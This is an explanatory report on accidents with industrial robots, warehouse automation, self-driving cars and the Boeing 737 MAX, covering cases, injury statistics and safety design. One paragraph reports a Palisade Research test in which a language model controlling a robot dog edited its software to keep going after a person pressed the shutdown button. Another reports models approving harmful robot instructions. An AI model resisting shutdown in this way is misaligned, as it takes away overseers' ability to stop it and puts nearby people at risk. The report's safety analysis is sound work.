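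The newest official records contain few details. The first case in OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the word "robot" is that of a worker who died in February 2024 when a robot arm crushed the worker's chest. The same list includes an employee who died of natural causes, so researchers have to read each case before counting it. In Japan, the Shizuoka Labour Bureau's *死亡災害発生状況(1月把握分)* (2026) describes a temporary worker on a welding line who leaned in to check the equipment in June 2025. A parts-handling robot trapped the worker, who died the following January.

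### Robert Williams, 1979

Robert Williams, 25, helped operate an automated storage system at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. Its robots fetched heavy castings from racks several storeys high. On 25 January 1979 the system was running slowly, and Williams reportedly climbed into a rack to get parts by hand, according to Guinness World Records' *First human killed by a robot*. The arm of a one-ton robot hit him in the head and killed him instantly. Layne adds that the robot kept working and it took another 30 minutes to find his body.

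Williams's family sued the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries, arguing that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a noise to warn people it was coming. The jury awarded the family $10 million, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*. A verdict is weaker evidence than an engineering investigation, but the basic sequence is clear enough. Williams entered the robot's space because of a fault, and the robot neither detected him nor stopped when it hit him.

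Safety researchers were slow to learn of his death. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, described a later death as the first publicly documented one in the US. In 1984 NIOSH investigated the death of a worker who had entered a die-casting robot's cell without switching off the power, even though he had 15 years of die-casting experience and had finished a week of robotics training three weeks earlier, according to *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System*.

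### The packing plant in South Korea, 2023

On the evening of 7 November 2023, a robot killed a man in his forties at a pepper sorting and packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. The robot lifted boxes of peppers and stacked them on pallets. CBS News (2023) reported that the man, who worked for a company that installed industrial robots, had come to check whether this one was working properly. The Independent's *South Korea robot crushes man to death* says that problems with the robot's sensor had delayed a planned test by two days. While the man was checking the sensor, the robot's arm gripped him and pressed him against a conveyor belt, crushing his face and chest.

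News reports around the world described the death as a case of mistaken identity. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023), relaying the Yonhap news agency, reported that the robot had apparently failed to tell the man from the boxes. That would be a perception error, like the one in the invented parcel depot.

Early evidence pointed more to human error than to a fault in the machine, according to *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, an Associated Press report in the Daily Herald. Police officers told the agency that the robot was a simple machine for moving boxes and did not use advanced AI. One officer rejected the idea that it had confused a person with a box. He said camera footage showed the man approaching with a box in his hands, which could have triggered the sensor.

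The international press does not seem to have reported a final conclusion from the investigation, so the cause is still uncertain. But a sensor that detects whether something is in the pick-up position can start the arm when a man is there, without mistaking him for a box. On the available evidence, this was a fatal accident with simpler automation and should not count as a failure of AI.

A similar accident had happened at an Australian fertiliser factory. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Safety alert 06/2013* (2013) describes a machine operator who entered the fenced area around a stacking robot with the power still on and accidentally set off a light sensor. The robot's arm then trapped him against steel rollers. Someone had added a gate after the robot was installed, and a gap in the fence let people squeeze through without triggering any safety device.

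Driverless vehicles pose the same danger, with no fence to separate them from workers. At a US water bottling plant in 2015, the raised forks of a driverless forklift came down on a warehouse worker and killed him. *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (eLCOSH, 2018) reports that strips of torn plastic wrapping often blocked the vehicles' sensors. Layne describes what appears to be the same accident and says the worker was removing debris when the vehicle started again.

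In these cases, a worker approached a machine that still had power because of a small fault. Better machine perception might have saved some of these workers. Locking the power off would have protected all of them, though the man in Goseong may have needed it on to test the sensor.

### Fewer injuries in factories, more in some warehouses

Accident records include workers injured by robots, but not those who no longer have to lift castings or breathe welding fumes because robots do the work. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (2022), by Rania Gihleb, Osea Giuntella and co-authors, measured the overall effect by comparing US regions where industries had adopted more or fewer industrial robots. It found that an increase in robot exposure of one standard deviation, a typical difference between regions, reduced injuries by about 1.2 a year per 100 workers. The same increase in Germany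 reduced the physical intensity of work by 4% and disability by 5%.

This is probably because robots take over dangerous and exhausting tasks. But the US regions with more robots also had more deaths related to drugs and alcohol, so not everyone may have been better off. Suresh and colleagues cite research on developing countries where injury rates rose in the first years after robots arrived and fell later, as safety rules took effect.

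At many Amazon warehouses, mobile robots carry shelves to workers, who no longer have to walk miles a day to find products. In 2020 the journalist Will Evans of Reveal, a US investigative news organisation, analysed the company's internal injury records for 2016 to 2019. He found that serious injuries were about 50% more common at warehouses with robots than at those without. Workers who had picked about 100 items an hour now had targets of up to 400. Amazon disputed this interpretation of its records and said it recorded injuries more thoroughly than other companies.

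*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, a study of Amazon warehouses by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiran Ravindran, found a more mixed effect. Robots were associated with about 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more of the less severe ones. If a warehouse without robots had four injuries of each kind per 100 workers, these changes would reduce severe injuries to 2.4 and increase the others to 7.1, raising the total from 8 to 9.5.

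The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Evans counted an injury as serious if it led to time off or lighter duties, while Burtch and his colleagues counted one as severe only if it led to lost workdays. A sore shoulder that put someone on lighter duties could therefore be serious in Evans's study and less severe in Burtch's. Both Evans and Burtch's team point to fast, repetitive work as a cause of the extra injuries.

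The factory and warehouse results can both be right because they concern different machines. A welding robot replaces a person's dangerous movements, whereas a robot that brings shelves to a worker makes the person repeat the remaining movements faster. Managers set the target for items picked per hour, so they could keep the robots and lower the target. That could change if machine-learning software set the pace and was optimized only for output.

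### What changes when the robot learns

A conventional safety scanner detects whether something is within a certain distance, without having to identify it. A robot that uses a camera and a learned model to recognise people can miss someone in an unusual posture or poor light, much as the software in self-driving cars can misidentify what is on the road. Even a model that misses only one person in 10,000 will miss one a day on average if it runs on 200 robots that each have 50 people a day entering their space.

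Slow perception is also dangerous. If the system in the earlier example took 0.5 seconds to react instead of 0.1, the worker and robot would approach each other for another 0.4 seconds at a combined 2.6 metres a second, raising the safe distance from 1.86 metres to 2.90. If a language model controlled stopping and took two seconds to respond, the safe distance would be 6.80 metres.

Testing can't easily make up for this. A common target for robots' safety circuits is less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a learned system meets that target would take about 3 million hours without such a failure. That would take one robot more than 340 years, or a thousand robots about four months. Engineers set the target for component failures, so it doesn't translate exactly to perception errors, but the scale of the problem is similar. Retraining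 the model could also make earlier test results unreliable.

The simplest safeguard is to let the learned system control how the robot works while a separate, conventional system, such as a scanner that detects people, controls whether it can move. If the model misclassifies a technician, the scanner still stops the arm, so the technician is in much less danger. The same principle applies to keeping a trading program's limits in software that the program can't alter. The safeguard works less well when the robot has to touch people or work within reach of them, because the scanner would constantly stop it.

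Some manufacturers will want learned models to perform the safety function itself. From January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour. A model that stays fixed after training may be exempt, depending on how regulators interpret the rule.

### Robots that take instructions from language models

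A language model can plan a robot's task and leave the detailed movements to other software. In late 2025 Andon Labs, the company behind the AI-run shops, ran *Butter-Bench*, a test in which several models used a robot vacuum cleaner to deliver butter in an office. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people averaged 95%. Some models drove the robot down stairs. Newer models may well do better, and a vacuum cleaner can do little harm, but the same kind of error would be more dangerous with a forklift.

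Language models can also approve harmful tasks for robots. In *LLM-driven robots risk enacting discrimination, violence, and unlawful actions* (2025), Andrew Hundt and colleagues found that every model they tested approved at least one instruction that could cause serious harm. Most accepted taking a wheelchair or other mobility aid away from its user. The models were already old when the study was published, and they answered in text without moving a real robot. The study is therefore evidence that instructions need checking, but it can't show how often a current robot would hurt someone.

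In early 2026 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, put a language model in charge of a robot dog with a shutdown button. In some runs, the model saw a person press the button and changed the robot's software so that the robot would keep going. The model could do this because the button sent its signal through software that the model could edit. A switch that physically cuts the motors' power would have stopped the robot whatever the model did.

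### Why a humanoid is hard to stop

Cutting the power is a good way to stop a fixed arm because its brakes lock when the current stops. A two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, so it falls if someone cuts its power. A 70-kilogram robot with its centre of gravity 0.9 metres up can release about 600 joules as it falls, roughly as much as a 20-kilogram sack dropped from three metres. It can also land on someone standing as far away as its own height. For a robot 1.7 metres tall, that nearly doubles the safe distance calculated earlier.

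A humanoid could instead crouch or sit down before its power goes off, which may be its safest way to stop. This takes longer, so people have to stay further away. It also relies on the balancing software, which is often a learned controller and may be the part whose failure made the stop necessary.

An accident in 2025 suggests how such a controller can fail. A Unitree H1 humanoid belonging to REK, a company that stages robot fights, thrashed violently while hanging from a support. The company's head said the team had switched on the full-body controller while the robot's feet were off the ground. If so, a program designed for balancing on a floor kept commanding movements to correct a fall, which could not work while the robot was hanging. The company's explanation has not been independently investigated.

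In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company, claiming that it had dismissed him for raising safety concerns. He alleged that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull and that one had malfunctioned and cut a gash about six millimetres deep in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the claims and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. Impact tests could show how much force the robots exert, and Gruendel says he carried some out.

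Existing standards don't fit humanoid robots well. ISO 10218 applies to robots in industrial settings. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can reach, so the standard would not apply to a humanoid in someone's home. In 2025 an ISO group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance. For now, a factory can keep humanoids in a fenced area wide enough for them to fall over in, but that gives up much of the reason for buying a robot shaped like a person, which is to use it in places designed for people.

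## Crashes of self-driving cars and failures of automated flight control

A self-driving car shares the road with people who may step out anywhere, while a factory robot can be kept behind a fence. Self-driving cars provide some of the best evidence on AI accidents because they record what their software was computing and US companies must report crashes. Several of the cases in this section are real incidents with AI systems. Passenger jets use simpler automation, and a faulty design on the Boeing 737 MAX led to 346 deaths.

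### From camera to brake

Self-driving software traditionally works in four stages. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a class such as "pedestrian" or "vehicle". Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and speed that avoid those predicted positions. Control turns the plan into steering, braking and acceleration.

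A mistake at one stage carries over to the next. Suppose a woman is 5 metres to the left of the car's path and walking towards it at 1.4 metres a second, and the car will reach her crossing point in 3.5 seconds. If the software predicts that she will keep walking, it calculates that she will be almost directly in front of the car by then, and the car brakes. If it treats her as a stationary object, it predicts that she will stay 5 metres away, and the car keeps its speed even if planning and control work perfectly.

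Perception usually relies on models trained on data. Programmers used to write most of the planning rules, but newer systems learn more of the planning, and some use one neural network for nearly everything between the cameras and the steering wheel. That makes it harder to tell which stage failed.

Driver assistance steers and controls speed while a person watches the road and must be ready to take over at any moment. SAE International, which sets standards for vehicles, calls this Level 2. A driverless car at Level 4 does all the driving within a limited area or set of conditions, and must stop safely if something fails. The car in the first case below was a prototype driverless car with an employee on board as a backup.

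### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

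| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software computed |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object, not moving |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle, not moving |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle, not moving |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane |
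| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | The operator turns the wheel and takes over |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time. The software normally predicted an object's path from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's class. After each change, it usually treated her as stationary. When the class stayed the same for a moment, it predicted that she would travel along the lane like a car or a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

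The car was about 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. It could have stopped in about 29 metres at the hardest braking the software was allowed to use, so a correct prediction then would have left ample room. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. But Uber's engineers knew about this crash when they revised the software, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle a different one.

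Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. The operator was supposed to deal with emergencies, but the car didn't warn her when the delay began. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely, not just to make it less severe.

When the delay began, the car had about 22 metres left and needed about 27 to stop. Immediate braking at the software's maximum would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. However, Uber limited how abruptly the braking could build up, and within that limit the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph, unless braking had slowed its arrival enough for her to get clear. Discarding her earlier positions therefore probably mattered more than suppressing the braking.

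The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road with its own system on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These were the manufacturer's own simulations and assumed perfect sensors, but they suggest that Uber disabled a useful safeguard.

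While the car was moving, the operator spent about a third of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. She said she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction. According to Fortune, she was watching a video on a mobile device. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

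The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor safety culture and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber.

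The Tempe crash was a real accident involving an AI system, but learned software was only part of the cause. The system's changing classifications of Herzberg probably came from learned models, but people had written the rules that discarded her earlier positions and delayed the braking.

### San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car, and drove away. According to Cruise, its car could not avoid hitting her. The car stopped, but its software classified the collision as a side impact, although the woman was in front of the car. The car then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres), dragging her underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

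Pulling out of traffic is sensible after a minor side impact, but it was disastrous here because the software had misjudged where she was and no driver was there to get out and look. A test that measures only how well a car avoids collisions would miss this failure, because it happened after the collision.

Cruise then failed to tell regulators clearly what had happened. Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which wrote a 195-page report, according to Smart Cities Dive. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's staff intended to show regulators the full video, but connection problems sometimes stopped it from playing, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud (Fortune, 2024). Cruise also gave journalists an incomplete video. The firm found that Cruise had been fixated on blaming the other driver.

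California suspended Cruise's driverless licence on 24 October 2023. In November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay $500,000. The next month, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. The case gives reason for caution about crash data in general, because the company that runs a driverless car usually holds the best recording of what the car did.

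### Drivers who stop watching

Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise constantly. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). It included 467 of them in its closing summary, with 54 injuries and 14 deaths. Most of the rest were another driver's fault, had too little evidence to assess, or happened when Autopilot was not fully on.

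In 211 crashes, the Tesla ran into a vehicle, person or object in front of it. NHTSA had enough data on 109 of these to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those. A car at 65 mph travels about 145 metres in five seconds. Where NHTSA could identify the driver's response, 82% of drivers had not braked or had braked only in the last second.

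These drivers had still passed Tesla's checks that they were paying attention. At the time, the checks relied heavily on whether the driver's hands moved the steering wheel, which doesn't show where someone is looking. Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering, then turned its own steering off. Other companies' systems let the driver steer and then resumed steering. NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control.

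Over-reliance on automation means trusting a system so much that one stops checking it. Improving the system can worsen over-reliance enough to increase crashes. Suppose a system makes 100 dangerous mistakes per million miles and an alert driver corrects 99 of them, leaving one crash. An improved version makes only 10, but the driver sees mistakes so rarely that she stops paying close attention and corrects only eight, leaving two crashes.

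The Tempe operator's situation was similar. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. It is risky to rely on people to spend hours watching closely for something that almost never happens. Cameras that track the driver's eyes can help, as can a second person in the car.

NHTSA's counts can't show whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall. Tesla received data mostly from crashes in which an airbag or similar device deployed, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to US police. Tesla's own comparisons used the same kind of crashes, so they also leave out those in which no such device deployed.

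In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash in a case about over-reliance on Autopilot. George McGee had been driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019 when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through the end of a road at about 60 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend. Tesla argued that McGee alone was responsible because he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, and Tesla said it would appeal. The verdict shows that a warning to stay attentive may not protect a manufacturer in court, but it is weaker evidence about the crash's technical cause.

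In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings and checks. The following April, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, and listed 20 crashes. In October 2025 the agency began investigating Tesla's more advanced system, sold as Full Self-Driving, after reports of incidents including cars running red lights and entering the wrong lane. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* cites 58 incident reports behind that investigation. The reports justified an investigation but did not establish a defect, and this system also requires a driver to supervise it.

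### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has by far the largest published record of driverless travel. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars were in, regardless of fault, with an estimate of how many human drivers would have been in over the same distance. Some of the counts in the table are calculated from the reductions it reports.

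| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, so chance could have affected it. The true average for that distance could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 serious crashes, but even 8.8 would be 85% below the human estimate.

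The estimate for human drivers comes from police reports and traffic data for the same counties, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to the police, and raises the estimate to include them. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to match. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference. Waymo has no comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers.

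Waymo's researchers chose the benchmark and made the comparison, but journals have peer-reviewed the methods, and anyone can download the mileage and a list of the crashes. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) says that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the company's safety claim. The journalist Timothy B. Lee runs the newsletter and has published his Waymo analyses in Ars Technica, so these probably count as one check. Analysts have raised another limitation, that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

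Waymo's cars still injure people. In January 2026 one hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica. Waymo said that the car slowed from 17 mph to under 6 before the impact, and that an attentive human would have hit the child harder (quoted in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*, 2026). Even if the car braked faster than a person could, a careful driver might have approached the school more slowly. The NTSB and NHTSA opened investigations.

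### How many miles would prove a fleet safe?

Deaths are the outcome people worry about most, but they are too rare to give a quick answer. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive. They used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet is exactly as dangerous as that, its chance of driving *N* miles without a death is

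e^(−1.09*N* / 100 million)

This probability falls to 5% when *N* is about 275 million. A fleet that drives 275 million miles without a death has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse than the human average. If someone does die, the fleet has to drive further to show the same thing.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
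| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

At the end of June 2026, Waymo was just under 4 million miles short of the figure in the first row. At more than 2 million miles a week, it would have passed that figure within about two weeks, but the first row assumes no deaths, and Waymo cars have been involved in two fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing a person in another vehicle. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo that was waiting for a pedestrian, and another driver then hit and killed him. With two deaths, the fleet would need 578 million miles, about twice what it had driven by June.

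Other people appear to have caused both deaths. Wilkins wrote in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses* (December 2025) that Waymo had yet to cause a human death. But the national rate counts deaths regardless of fault, so excluding these two would make the comparison unfair.

The national rate is also a poor match for Waymo's driving. It includes rural roads and freeways, and it divides the deaths in a two-car crash by the miles of both cars, whereas Waymo's rate divides the deaths in a crash with a human driver by Waymo's miles alone. This makes the fleet look worse. At the national rate, one would expect about three deaths over 271 million miles, so two is too close to support a conclusion. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to test its effect on deaths.

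Estimating the death rate accurately would take even longer. A fleet with the same death rate as the human average would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, with roughly 96 deaths, before the rate was known to within about 20%. Such calculations also assume that the cars stay the same, but Waymo keeps changing its software and combines all versions in its statistics. So although the evidence that its cars cause fewer injuries is strong, it can't rule out a new fault in the latest version.

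### One fault and one repair for thousands of cars

A fleet of cars that run the same software can make the same mistake everywhere, whereas one human driver's misunderstanding of the law on school buses doesn't spread to other drivers. Similarly, traders that use the same model may all misread the same headline. Suppose 3,000 cars each meet a stopped school bus once a week and wrongly pass it one time in a hundred. The fleet would commit about 30 violations a week, but someone watching a single car would wait about two years on average to see one.

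US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. Waymo's self-driving cars usually stopped, but some then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. According to the company's recall documents, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the software was also designed not to block buses. While waiting, a car could wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off. The recall covered software from the release of 20 August 2025 onwards, so an update probably introduced the fault or made it worse.

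Austin's school district documented 19 violations by late November, including one in which a student was still in the road. In December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. A software recall doesn't require anyone to bring in a car. Waymo had already updated the fleet by 17 November, but the violations continued. The district asked Waymo to stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, and the company refused.

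One later violation involved a human error. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human-driven cars also passed the bus.

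In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after the repair, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo reported no injuries from the original fault and said it had received no citations since March.

An update can reach a whole fleet of self-driving cars within a day, while a mechanic would need months to fix thousands of cars one by one. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo drove into a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that all 3,791 cars in the fleet had an interim update by the end of that day.

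The update in April restricted where the cars could drive in bad weather. Restrictions like this are easier to get right than changes to how a car recognises danger, but they can also fail. Eight Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo restricted where the cars could drive, but three more entered closed lanes on 9 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. California then banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways across the US, The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported. Nobody was hurt in these incidents.

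A second recall that November involved a mistake like the one in Tempe. In both cases, the software detected something important and then lost the information it needed a few seconds later. This time, a Waymo correctly stopped for a police officer directing traffic, but passing vehicles hid the officer from view. The software did not retain the signal to stop, and the car drove into the junction and hit another vehicle.

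A fleet of self-driving cars can also overload the remote staff who assist it. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many traffic lights went dark at once, and Waymo's cars sent so many precautionary requests for confirmation that staff could not answer them all quickly enough. Some cars blocked junctions while they waited.

Companies can reduce the danger of shared faults by installing an update on a few cars first. If a new fault causes one violation per 1,000 car-days, a trial with 50 cars would produce one every 20 days on average, while releasing the update to 3,000 cars immediately would produce about three a day. But a trial in summer might miss a fault that appears only around school buses or in snow.

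### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added MCAS, a program that lowered the nose by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS followed fixed rules and was not an AI system. It acted when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

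On 29 October 2018, the sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots brought it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again, more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The day before, a different crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft and survived by switching off the motor that moved the tail.

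On 10 March 2019, another faulty reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. By then Boeing had told pilots how to respond, and the crew switched off the motor. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail back by hand. They apparently switched the motor on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. All 157 people on board died.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within a few seconds, but the faulty sensor also set off other alarms, which made it harder to work out what was wrong. The 737 pilots could not regain control even though they were paying full attention. Uber similarly assumed that an operator would take over in an emergency, but the operator in Tempe was not watching.

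Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide, for 20 months in the US. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree too much. It also acts only once each time the sensors indicate a high nose, and it can't push the nose down further than the pilots can correct.

The two crashes are strong evidence that automation can kill hundreds of people when it has too much control, relies on a single input and leaves pilots only seconds to respond. They also show that an official approval process can miss such a design. The same could be true of an AI system, but the crashes don't show how often a learned system would misread a situation. Such a system might have detected that the faulty reading did not fit the aircraft's speed and altitude, or it might have failed in another way that nobody had thought to test for.

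A second sensor would not prevent every failure either. The car in Tempe had radar, lidar and cameras, all apparently working, and its software still got Herzberg's path wrong. Once investigators had found the fault in MCAS, engineers could write a rule that blocked it and test the rule directly. But a year after Waymo thought it had fixed the school-bus problem in November 2025, regulators were still asking whether the repair had worked.
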